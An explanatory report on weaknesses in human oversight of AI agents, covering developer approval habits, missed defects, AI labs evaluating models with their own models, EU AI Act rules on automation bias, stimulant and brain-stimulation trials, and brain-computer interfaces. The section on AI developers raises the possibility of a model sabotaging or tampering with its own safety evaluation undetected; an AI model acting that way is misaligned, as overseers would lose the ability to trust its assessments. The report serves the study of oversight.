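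A survey of 203 developers suggests that people who carefully check the code an AI agent writes don't necessarily check its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Code review can't make up for careless approvals, because a command that uploads a password may leave no trace in the finished code.

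Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

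Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. The freedom given to agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. If a company lets staff choose their own settings, its oversight may therefore depend more on which developer is using the agent than on how risky the work is. All of this comes from developers' descriptions of their own habits, and careless reviewers may not know how careless they are.

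### Finished work that its authors don't understand

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud while working with a coding agent. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, a data-science task the company had once used in hiring. The instructions warned that the data didn't record who had left, so participants had to find a reasonable substitute.

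Without human guidance, the agent tended to create circular labels. For example, it might label everyone who works long hours as likely to leave, then train a model to predict that label from working hours. The model would be over 90% accurate on those labels but provide no information about who actually leaves.

Fifteen participants produced a trained model, and 11 of those models had this flaw. None of the 11 participants responsible noticed it, including four with relevant expertise. Two participants had asked AI to check the work, one by having agents criticise each other's work and the other by asking the agent whether it had met all the requirements. Both handed in complete work that still had the flaw.

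People who delegated more finished more of the task and understood less of what they had produced. Two designers completed every required part but couldn't answer any of the questions about how their model worked. At the other extreme, a data scientist answered every question correctly but finished only an eighth of the work.

Ma and colleagues also report that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weak. Participants with a good understanding of their work scored 62% for validity and the others 51%, which was not a significant difference. The study had only 20 participants and a half-hour limit, so it is more useful for identifying ways oversight can fail than for estimating how often it fails. Some of the failures weren't specific to AI use. In a later exercise without an agent, nobody noticed that a written conclusion didn't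 match the near-zero correlations it was meant to describe.

Participants also often overestimated how involved they would be. Seven of the 12 novices kept less control than they had said they would, and none kept more. An organisation that asks staff how closely they supervise their agents may therefore get overly optimistic answers.

Confidence was no better a guide in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study of 36 people. A coding agent wrote short programs, some of which had a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions, but they missed 43 of 71 such defects. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence four or five out of five.

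Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so practice at using an agent may not make people better at checking its work.

People who found the defects also spent a larger share of their time not typing than those who didn't (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager who measured oversight by clicks and keystrokes could mistake careful reviewing for idleness.

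### AI developers' use of their own models

AI developers also have to oversee agents' work, and they decide whether a new model is safe to release. eWeek's *Anthropic Warning* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic as of May 2026, and engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Unless the time available for review has grown as fast, each line now gets less human attention.

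Some of the tests also depend on Anthropic's own models. Opus 4.6 debugged the infrastructure for its own evaluation, and Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview review the alignment assessment of Opus 4.7. According to the published review, that assessment was put together under time pressure.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that the evaluator models came largely from the same family as the model under test. Their agreement may therefore reflect shared assumptions.

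*Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, describes Anthropic's test of whether Claude models rated a transcript more favourably when told that Claude had written it. The effect was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, but an older model, Haiku 4.5, showed clearer favouritism.

This is reassuring about favouritism but reveals little about shared blind spots. To test for those, researchers would need to take transcripts with known problems and compare which problems each model missed.

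Anthropic has also defended its assessments by arguing, in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, that the model couldn't have undermined its own alignment assessment, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks. This argument gets weaker as models improve. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* criticizes Anthropic for largely dismissing the risk from the debugging because it had found no evidence of danger. One would also expect to find no evidence if a model had tampered with the measurements.

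When tests become too easy for a model, developers may rely instead on the opinions of people who use it. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the independent evaluator METR, examined Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. That conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had already reached the top of most of the autonomy tests.

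Those staff had seen the model do real research, which few tests can reproduce. But they worked for the company that wanted to release it, and people can misjudge whether AI helps them. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers believed that AI had sped them up, although it had made them 19% slower.

AI has also started to do research on oversight. In April 2026, Anthropic presented an automated researcher that works on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of using a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model. People then have to judge whether an AI's findings about supervising AI are sound.

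Another kind of aid translates a model's internal activity into text that overseers can use as evidence. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's researchers are making progress with such tools. The company already runs monitors based on them, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

These tools could make overseers more independent by giving them more to go on than what the model writes about itself. But overseers would still be reading a translation, which they usually couldn't check against the original.

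### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, companies design agents to finish tasks quickly and leave users to approve a stream of actions they can't follow, so users stop paying attention and eventually lose the skills they would need to step in.

Mitchell and colleagues support this with evidence from users of AI systems. Users of coding agents report approval fatigue. Experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume code is correct if it passes its tests. People prefer models that agree with them. Their evidence also includes research on deskilling and the study of brain activity during essay writing.

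Much of this evidence is about people using AI rather than overseeing it, and studies of lasting skill loss have mixed results. There is stronger evidence that overseers get worse within a single session, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests grew. But tired people can recover overnight, so to show that oversight causes lasting harm, researchers would have to follow overseers for months and test them when they were rested.

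Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while its plan is still unfolding. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

A harder objection is that people need help to read everything agents produce. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with AI-written code. When Dissanayake's participants found and fixed a hidden defect, they spent about 11 minutes on a task involving a single function. At that pace, a reviewer would get through about 40 functions in a working day. If an agent writes several hundred, the reviewer has to use an aid or leave most of the code unread.

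Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this, recommending automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgment so that people can concentrate on decisions that do. The volume of work justifies some aids, but not all. A separate check that ignores the agent's explanations saves time, like the agent's own summary, but is harder for the agent to influence.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act places its oversight requirements on providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems. Under Article 14(4)(b), providers must enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the only psychological bias the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first explicit mention of a cognitive bias in EU law.

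They argue that the duty falls on only some of those who can prevent the problem. A provider controls the interface and the instructions. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls the overseer's workload, training and working conditions, and these can also cause automation bias. For example, a bank could buy a well-designed credit-scoring system and then give each clerk 300 decisions a day to check.

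Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers should still share the duty to make overseers aware of this bias, as far as deployers control its causes.

The duty would be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad approval doesn't prove bias, because the overseer might have made the same mistake alone. Proving bias would normally require many decisions and some agreement on what the right ones were, and people may not agree where fairness is at stake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the overseer's training or timestamps showing how long each decision took.

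Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, since fact-checkers in experiments by Jain and colleagues over-relied on AI even after reading warnings. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act should be read as requiring measures that actually reduce the bias, and that technical standards should refer to current research on what works. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, also warned in 2025 that common assumptions about human oversight are often mistaken.

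Article 6(3) leaves another gap, because it lets providers decide for themselves that a system in a sensitive area isn't high-risk, for example because it only supports a human assessment. The oversight duties then don't apply. But if people routinely follow the system's suggestions, it may in effect be making the decisions.

European data protection law sets a stricter test. Under the EU Court of Justice's ruling in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, a lender's decision can count as automated if it depends decisively on an automated score, even if a person has the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

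According to the National Law Review (July 2026), the AI Act's postponed high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14(4)(b) of the EU AI Act, the provision on automation bias, concerns reliance on the output of the high-risk system itself. If a clerk overseeing a credit-scoring system asks a separate chatbot whether each score looks reasonable, over-reliance on the chatbot falls outside the provision's wording, even if the chatbot runs on the same model as the scoring system. A court might treat the choice of chatbot as part of the competence and support that Article 26(2) requires, but that article doesn't mention such tools. Neither provision mentions drugs or implants that an overseer might use to stay alert, although employment or medical law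 might apply to those.

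## Drug and brain stimulation trials

A stimulant can change how carefully people look, how sure they feel and what they are willing to approve, though it can't pass on an AI's mistakes as an AI-written summary or recommendation can. Researchers have tested such effects mostly in healthy volunteers, who took one or a few doses and then did laboratory tasks.

Most "smart drugs" act on the chemicals that nerve cells release to signal to each other and then reabsorb. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) explain in *Not so smart?* that methylphenidate blocks the reabsorption of dopamine, which affects motivation, and to a lesser extent of noradrenaline, which affects alertness. Dextroamphetamine also does this and makes cells release more dopamine. Modafinil weakly blocks dopamine reabsorption and changes the levels of several other chemicals, but researchers still don't fully understand how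 it keeps people awake.

### Small gains in rested people

Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, combined 47 studies of people who were not short of sleep. They measured effects on much the same scale as Hedges' g. An effect of 0.12 would put the average person on the drug ahead of about 55% of people on placebo, and an effect of 0.42 would put them ahead of about 66%. Asterisks mark the statistically significant effects:

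| Ability | Modafinil | Methylphenidate | Dextroamphetamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests together | 0.12* | 0.21* | 0.21 |
| Sustained attention | −0.13 | 0.42* | 1.08 |
| Holding back a wrong response | 0.27 | 0.27* | 0.21 |
| Recall | 0.09 | 0.43* | −0.10 |
| Updating what one has in mind | 0.28* | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Methylphenidate's effect on sustained attention is the most relevant to someone watching for rare faults, but the estimate comes from only five studies. Roberts and colleagues conclude that dextroamphetamine doesn't improve cognition. Their figures don't establish this, because dextroamphetamine's overall effect was the same size as methylphenidate's, though less certain. Its large estimated effect on sustained attention comes from three studies with very different results.

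The true effects may be smaller than these. Roberts and colleagues left out 22 papers that lacked usable data, and many of those had found no effect. For modafinil, *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) combined 19 trials and got a similar overall effect of 0.10.

Battleday and Brem (2015) were more optimistic in *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects*. They found that modafinil improved attention and learning in only about half of the studies that used simple tests, but consistently in studies that used more complex ones. A few studies found that it made people worse at creative thinking. If the benefits grow with the complexity of the task, simple tests would understate how much modafinil could help an overseer.

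### More effort and slightly worse choices

Bowman and colleagues found no such benefit on a complex task. They gave 40 volunteers aged 18 to 35 packing problems, which involve choosing the most valuable combination of items within a weight limit. Suppose a bag holds 10 kg and the items are a £66 drill weighing 6 kg and two £50 lamps weighing 5 kg each. The drill is worth the most per kilogram, but once it is in the bag neither lamp fits. The best choice is the two lamps, worth £100. An overseer with two hours and a long list of code changes has to make a similar choice about which ones to check.

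The volunteers came in four times, at least a week apart, and took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo in random order. The doses were at the high end of medical practice. On each visit they tried eight problems twice.

Volunteers found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change this. The drugs did make them work harder. On methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem and moved items in or out of the bag about six more times. On dextroamphetamine, they spent 19 seconds longer and made seven more moves. The increases on modafinil were smaller and not significant.

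Despite the extra work, people submitted less valuable bags on the drugs (p = 0.02), though the difference was apparently only about 0.3% of the best possible value. *Pharmaceutical enhancement of complex problem-solving in healthy adults*, which appears to be the trial's registration, lists closeness to the best solution as a secondary outcome, so this result deserves less weight than a primary outcome would.

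Bowman and colleagues also report a large fall in the quality of effort, which they define as the average value gained per move. This measure exaggerates the harm, because anyone who makes more moves to reach an equally good bag will score lower. The first full bag that people put together, before they started swapping items, is better evidence. On the drugs, it had less in common with the best solution, which suggests that people began less systematically.

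The drugs also seemed to affect people differently. People who gained more value per move than average on placebo tended to gain less than average on each drug, and those below average on placebo tended to be above average on each drug. Standard tests of memory, planning and reaction time didn't predict who would do worse, so an employer couldn't have used them to decide whom to medicate. People who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, which is odd because the two drugs act in similar ways. The study had only 40 participants, so these individual differences need confirming.

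An organisation could easily misread such effects, because a reviewer who spends half a minute longer on every file looks more diligent even if the extra time doesn't improve the verdicts.

### Larger gains in tired people

Stimulants do much more for people who are short of sleep. In *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* (Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2025), 11 military student pilots stayed awake for a night on two occasions, once with modafinil and once with a placebo. At intervals, they spent ten minutes pressing a key whenever a signal appeared. At 4 a.m. on placebo, they took 383 milliseconds on average to respond and had about 12 lapses (missed or very slow responses). On modafinil, they took 333 milliseconds and had about three lapses, close to their scores from the previous morning. The next afternoon, however,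 they were sleepier after modafinil than after placebo.

Caffeine might keep tired people alert nearly as well as modafinil. *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers* (Wingelaar-Jagt, Bottenheft and colleagues, 2022) tested 32 Dutch air force staff who had been awake for about 17 hours. Both 200 mg of modafinil and 300 mg of caffeine kept them more vigilant than a placebo did. Modafinil had a clear advantage over caffeine only at eight hours after the dose.

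These results could matter for someone monitoring AI agents overnight. But pressing a key quickly is a small part of oversight, and an alert reviewer can still accept a bad argument.

### Overconfidence under modafinil

An overseer who knows which verdicts are doubtful can ask for a second opinion on those. A drug that makes people overconfident could therefore do harm even if it makes them more accurate. Suppose a tired reviewer gets 70 of 100 verdicts right and refers 20 of the 30 wrong ones to a colleague, so ten mistakes go unchecked. If a drug raises the number of correct verdicts to 80 but the reviewer refers only five of the 20 wrong ones, 15 mistakes go unchecked.

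Baranski and Pigeau (1997), in *Self-monitoring cognitive performance during sleep-deprivation*, tested how well people on modafinil, dextroamphetamine or a placebo could judge their own performance. They found that modafinil led people to overestimate how well they were doing, especially two to four hours after a dose, but dextroamphetamine did not. *Modafinil, d-amphetamine and placebo during 64 hours of sustained mental work* (1995), apparently an earlier report on the same trial, describes 41 military volunteers who took three doses while going without sleep.

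Later tests give weaker support. In *Effects of modafinil on simulator driving and self-assessment of driving* (2008), 16 people used a driving simulator after a night awake. Modafinil helped them stay in their lane but had less effect on their reaction times and how often they left the road. They rated their driving more highly on the drug and may have been overconfident on short trips. Baranski's group also tested rested people, in *Effects of modafinil on cognitive and meta-cognitive performance*. On modafinil, their confidence in individual answers roughly matched their accuracy, and a tendency to overrate their performance on whole tasks was not statistically significant.

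Van Cutsem and colleagues asked their pilots to rate their performance before and after each reaction test. On placebo, these ratings correlated with reaction time at −0.35 and −0.47, so pilots who rated themselves highly tended to be faster. On modafinil, the ratings did not correlate significantly with reaction time.

The pilots' reaction times varied much less on modafinil, which explains part of the apparent loss of self-knowledge. Even if they had judged themselves exactly as well as on placebo, the narrower range alone would have weakened the correlations to roughly −0.2 and −0.3. A study of 11 people can't reliably distinguish such weak correlations from zero.

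Expectations may also affect confidence, since someone who senses that a pill is working may expect to do well. In the Dutch trial, participants guessed which of the three treatments they had taken and were right 57% of the time, compared with about 33% by chance. Many seem to have had some idea what they had taken, though Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues took the guesses as a sign that they didn't know.

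Stimulants might help people notice their mistakes. *Error awareness and the insula*, a review, links awareness of one's own errors to dopamine and noradrenaline, based mostly on evidence from drugs that raise both. But noticing a mistake just after making it is different from judging how reliable one has been over a whole evening, so a drug could improve one of these abilities and impair the other.

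### Drugs and willingness to harm others

Some of the clearest evidence that a drug can change people's moral choices comes from medicines that are not sold as smart drugs. Citalopram is an antidepressant that increases serotonin activity, and levodopa is a Parkinson's drug that the body turns into dopamine.

In 2010, Molly Crockett and colleagues reported that citalopram made people less willing to approve of harming one person to save several in hypothetical dilemmas. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, used real money and electric shocks. Volunteers made 172 choices between options such as more money with more shocks and less money with fewer. The shocks were for the volunteer in some choices and for a stranger in others. At the end, the researchers carried out one of the choices.

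People on placebo gave up about 35p to avoid each shock to themselves and 44p to avoid each shock to a stranger. People on citalopram gave up 60p and 73p, about two-thirds more. Over the whole experiment, they chose 35 fewer shocks for the stranger than people on placebo did.

Levodopa had a smaller effect. It reduced people's extra concern for the stranger (p = 0.040), and those who took it chose about ten more shocks for the stranger. This result is less secure because a direct test found no significant difference between the two drugs' effects on this extra concern.

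The citalopram experiments of 2010 and 2015 found effects in the same direction using different tasks, but Crockett led both, so the second is not an independent replication. The 2015 experiment found larger effects in people who received more of the drug relative to their body weight. This is evidence that the drug caused the effects, although lighter and heavier people may differ in other ways.

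The trial assigned citalopram at random, as the farming study did with its coin flip, so the drug caused the difference. No price for a stranger's pain is correct, so a test of competence would miss the change. The volunteers might have missed it too, since their reports of how they felt did not clearly differ from those of volunteers on placebo. An overseer deciding how much risk to patients a medical AI may accept makes a similar trade-off, and a two-thirds shift in the weight given to harm could reverse the decision.

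People disagree about whether such a shift is an improvement. *Normal Human Variation* describes an argument by Harris and Chan that a stronger aversion to harming others might have stopped Jasper Schuringa, an airline passenger, from overpowering a terrorist on Flight 253. The paper replies that the dilemmas in the early research involved harm to innocent people, and that nearly everyone agrees Schuringa was right to act. Someone recovering from depression might also think their judgment on medication better reflects their values.

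The experiments show that a drug can change moral choices without making people feel noticeably different, so a trial of any drug for overseers should check for such changes. They don't show that people who take antidepressants make unfaithful overseers. The volunteers were healthy and took a single dose, which may act differently from months of treatment. The levodopa results also don't show what methylphenidate or modafinil would do, though both also affect dopamine.

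### Electrical stimulation and its costs

The weak-current headsets sold to the public use transcranial direct current stimulation, which, unlike an implant, needs no surgery. The current between the electrodes is usually no more than two milliamps. Researchers think it makes nerve cells under an electrode slightly more or less likely to fire, depending on the direction of the current.

In 2013, Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh tested whether improving one ability would impair another. They stimulated people's brains during number learning and measured both how fast people learned and how automatic their knowledge became. Knowledge of ordinary digits is automatic for most adults. If a small 7 is next to a large 2, people are slower to say which is printed larger, because they can't help noticing that 7 is the bigger number.

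According to *Understanding the Effects of Transcranial Electrical Stimulation in Numerical Cognition*, a systematic review, the outcome depended on where the current went:

| Area stimulated | Speed of learning | Automatic use of what people had learned |
|---|---|---|
| Parietal cortex, towards the back of the head | Better | Worse |
| Prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead | Worse | Better |

A researcher who stimulated the parietal cortex and measured only learning speed would have reported a success.

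The idea that stimulation can improve one ability while impairing another has more support than this particular pattern. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* cites other experiments that found such trade-offs, involving mental calculation, visual attention and switching between rules. But *Modulating Neuronal Activity Produces Specific and Long-Lasting Changes in Numerical Competence* (Cohen Kadosh, Soskic and colleagues, 2010), an earlier experiment with made-up number symbols, found that parietal stimulation could either improve or impair automatic processing, depending on the direction of the current. Stimulating that area therefore does not always reduce automaticity.

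Results also vary with small changes in method and between people. *Anodal High-definition Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* found that stimulating the left parietal cortex, but not the right, helped with mental arithmetic. According to the systematic review, effects can depend on people's anxiety about mathematics and their existing ability, so a headset that helps one person oversee AI might not help another.

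### What a trial of oversight would need to measure

None of these trials asked people to check an AI's work, so any claim about oversight is a guess based on simpler tasks. Researchers could test this directly by giving reviewers a long series of AI answers, some with planted errors, and having each reviewer take the drug, a placebo and caffeine on separate days. They should test people both rested and tired, because if the drug helps only tired reviewers, an organisation could often let them sleep instead.

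A trial would need to count the right answers that reviewers reject as well as the errors they catch. Suppose an AI gives 200 answers, 20 of them wrong. On placebo, a reviewer rejects eight of the wrong answers and 18 of the right ones. On the drug, the same reviewer rejects ten of the wrong answers and 36 of the right ones. The drug raises the catch rate from 40% to 50%, but the reviewer is now only two and a half times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, down from four times.

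The trial should also record how confident reviewers are in each verdict and whether their catch rate falls during a session, as it did among Anthropic's testers. Some answers should come with a wrong recommendation from an AI assistant. The review *The neuroscience of social conformity* reports that methylphenidate can change how much people conform to a group's judgments. If the same applies to AI advice, the drug could affect a reviewer's independence even though it gives them no information about the answer.

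Small trials would probably miss effects of the size found in rested people. Researchers would need about 2,200 people, split into two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting modafinil's overall effect of 0.12. Testing everyone both on and off the drug would reduce this to about 330 if people's scores in the two conditions had a correlation of 0.7. Roberts and colleagues assumed that value when studies didn't report the correlation.

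To test value-faithfulness, the series should include cases with no agreed answer, such as how much risk a medical chatbot may take with a patient who wants an experimental treatment. Researchers could compare the verdicts people give after taking the drug with those they give after taking a placebo. Some days later, they could show participants both sets of their own verdicts, without saying which is which, and ask which ones they stand by.

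## Brain-computer interface trials

With a brain-computer interface, software has to infer the reviewer's verdict from brain signals, so it can record the wrong verdict even after the reviewer has decided. A stimulant doesn't add this risk because the reviewer still writes down the verdict.

### From electrode to output

Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, used a typical interface for reading speech from the brain. Tiny electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement, record the firing of nearby nerve cells. Software summarises this activity every 10 or 20 milliseconds, and a neural network estimates which speech sounds the person is trying to make. A language model then turns the sounds into likely words, using what it has learned about which words tend to follow one another.

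Other implants send current into the brain instead of reading its activity, and some do both. Alexander (2026), in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, describes a stroke patient who used one CorTec implant to control a computer and to receive stimulation that supported his recovery of movement. An implant that reads brain activity can misreport a person's decision, and stimulation adds the risk of changing that decision.

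### Human trials in late 2026

All publicly known trials still serve medical needs, mainly restoring communication or movement.

Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, threads electrodes into the brain and has more than 30 participants. In November 2026, US regulators allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the kind a company needs before it can apply to sell a device, according to *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026). The implant remains experimental. A Russian news report, *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (Jin, 2026), says that Neuralink trained a decoder on 50,000 hours of brain signals and achieved faster cursor control than healthy people have.

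Synchron passes a mesh of electrodes through a vein in the neck to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex, which avoids opening the skull. Ten people have received its first-generation implant, and one has used it for more than five years, according to Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026). One user could open apps and type on an iPad. In November 2026, Synchron paused enrollment in a trial of its second-generation implant because of a problem with an internal lead, though it had found no safety risk.

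Paradromics gave its first long-term trial participant an implant in June 2026. Paradromics (2026) reports that by September she was choosing her own words and talking to her grandchildren on the phone through the system. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film of electrodes on the brain's surface. It has tested the film in dozens of patients, mostly briefly during brain surgery they needed anyway. US regulators cleared the film in 2025 for up to 30 days' use.

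Academic groups have some of the best results. Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026) reports that Casey Harrell, who has the motor neuron disease ALS and takes part in the BrainGate trial, can now talk for twelve hours at a stretch. In Willsey, Shah and colleagues' *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (2025), a person with paralysis flew a virtual quadcopter.

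These numbers are too small to establish long-term safety. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) adds that some patients appear in more than one study and that long-term follow-up is incomplete. Someone who can't speak may reasonably accept that uncertainty, but it isn't worth accepting for a healthy person who wants to review AI output faster.

### How a language model can change a verdict

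Brain signals are noisy, so decoders use a language model's expectations to choose between words that the signals don't clearly distinguish. Suppose a reviewer tries to say "reject". The neural evidence favours "reject" over "accept" by 3 to 2, but the language model favours "accept" by 4 to 1, perhaps because most earlier reviews ended that way. If these are the only two options, the decoder multiplies the odds for "accept":

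(2/3) × (4/1) = 8/3

The chance of "accept" is therefore 8/11, or about 73%, and the decoder prints "accept" although the reviewer's brain activity pointed the other way.

The decoder may be working as intended. If four in five reviews end in acceptance, leaning towards "accept" makes it right more often. But most of its mistakes are then rejections misread as acceptances, and the organisation employs a reviewer to get those rejections.

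The problem gets worse as rejections become rarer. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, or about 32 for each one they refuse. If a reviewer made 1,000 decisions at that rate, about 30 would be rejections. Suppose the reviewer used a decoder whose neural evidence favoured the right word 90% of the time, always by 9 to 1. A language model that put the odds of "accept" at 32 to 1 would outweigh any evidence for "reject", so the decoder would output "accept" all 1,000 times.

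| Decoder uses | Decisions decoded correctly | Rejections that get through | Approvals misread as rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural evidence alone | 900 of 1,000 | 27 of 30 | 97 |
| Neural evidence and language model | 970 of 1,000 | 0 of 30 | 0 |

The second decoder is more accurate, but it prints "accept" whatever the reviewer tries to say.

Real speech decoders are unlikely to assign such extreme probabilities to a one-word verdict. A decoder with a more capable language model might, especially if the model can read the work under review. If that work includes an agent's report that a repair succeeded, the report would make "accept" a likely next word, so the agent's opinion could influence the decoded verdict even if the reviewer had ignored the report.

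Designers could avoid this by giving both verdicts equal odds. They could also add a confirmation step, in which the screen shows "accept" and the reviewer answers yes or no. The confirmation step helps only if the decoder isn't also biased toward "yes". With the same 9-to-1 neural evidence and no language model, it would catch 27 of the 30 wrong acceptances, but the reviewer would have to repeat 97 correct ones. A reviewer who can still move their eyes could confirm by looking at a symbol, which bypasses the decoder.

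The system could also record the raw evidence beside the result, for example "accept, 73%, but neural evidence favoured reject by 3 to 2". A colleague could then ask the reviewer to repeat doubtful verdicts. If two attempts each gave 9-to-1 evidence for "reject" and their errors were unrelated, the combined evidence of 81 to 1 would outweigh even the 32-to-1 expectation of "accept".

Asking users to confirm their messages is a weaker check when AI writes the options. Huxiu describes a Synchron chat feature that uses OpenAI's models to suggest replies, so that users don't have to spell out every word. A user who picks a suggestion has chosen it and would confirm it if asked. But if none of the suggestions contains an objection, the user has to spell one out letter by letter, while agreeing takes a single selection.

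### Unintended decoding of inner speech

Today's speech interfaces mostly require people to try to speak, which is tiring. Kunz and colleagues tested whether imagining the words (inner speech) would be enough. In four people with severely impaired speech, inner speech produced brain activity similar to that of attempted speech, but weaker. Three of them used inner speech to produce sentences in real time. The decoder got 14–33% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, which two participants tried, it got 26–54% wrong.

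A decoder trained only on attempted speech also picked up inner speech better than chance. Kunz and colleagues tested whether it could pick up private thoughts by asking two participants to count coloured shapes on a screen, without telling them to count in words. The decoded numbers tended to rise during each count. The researchers used a language model that ignored the preceding number, because an ordinary one might have produced this pattern by itself, since "four" often follows "three".

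The interface couldn't read people's reasoning. It produced more words when participants thought about something like a favourite film quote than when they tried to clear their minds, but the result was mostly gibberish. An approval takes only one word, though, so a reviewer who silently tries out "accept" before deciding on "reject" could approve something by accident.

Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. They trained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence, which worked on recorded data but still needs testing in real time. For people who want to use inner speech, they made the system wait for an imagined keyword before decoding anything. In one participant, the system correctly detected the keyword or its absence 98.75% of the time, which corresponds to 79 of 80 tests. At that rate, 400 uses a day would produce roughly five errors, some of which would only require repeating the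 keyword.

### AI copilots

An AI copilot goes beyond a decoder by guessing the user's goal and helping to reach it. Johannes Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, tested one at the University of California, Los Angeles, with three healthy people and one paralysed from the waist down. The participants wore electrode caps, which don't require surgery.

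In one task, participants steered a robotic arm to pick up a block and put it on a cross. A camera system located the blocks and crosses. Whenever the arm came within about 2.5 cm of one that was available, the copilot made it grasp or release automatically. Without the copilot, participants had to do this through the interface too. The study's supplement gives the number of successful attempts:

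| Participant | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Healthy, first | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Healthy, second | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Healthy, third | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

Each attempt at the single-block task ended when the participant put the block down anywhere or ran out of time. In a longer task, participants moved four blocks in a set order and could correct their mistakes. The paralysed participant succeeded at this task 93% of the time with the copilot, according to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that he took about six and a half minutes and couldn't complete the task without the copilot. Being able to correct mistakes probably explains part of the improvement over the single-block task, which is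 a further reason to make decoded verdicts reversible.

A second copilot helped the paralysed participant move a cursor to targets on a screen. The participant hit targets 3.9 times as fast with it, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Brain-AI System Translates Thoughts Into Movement*.

Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, points out that the study had only one patient and didn't use everyday tasks. The researchers had tested two other people with paraplegia for a day but didn't continue, because the participants' attempts to move their legs didn't produce clear enough signals.

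Fernández thinks the copilot helps without taking control away from the user, which seems right when the user wants something the copilot recognises. But it released blocks only on crosses, so someone who wanted to leave a block between two crosses would have had to work against it. An early version also once picked up the wrong block. A copilot for reviewers might similarly recognise only "approve", "approve with changes" and "ask for details", and nudge someone who wants to cancel the whole project towards one of those.

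### Whether decoded actions feel like the user's own

Users could catch such errors if a decoded action they didn't intend always felt wrong. Evans, Gale and colleagues tested this in *Visual feedback dominates the sense of agency for brain-machine actions* (2015). Volunteers controlled movement on a screen through a brain-computer interface, and the researchers sometimes showed them a different movement from the one the decoder had read. People usually felt less in control when this happened. But when the change corrected a badly controlled movement, a larger change could make them feel more in control.

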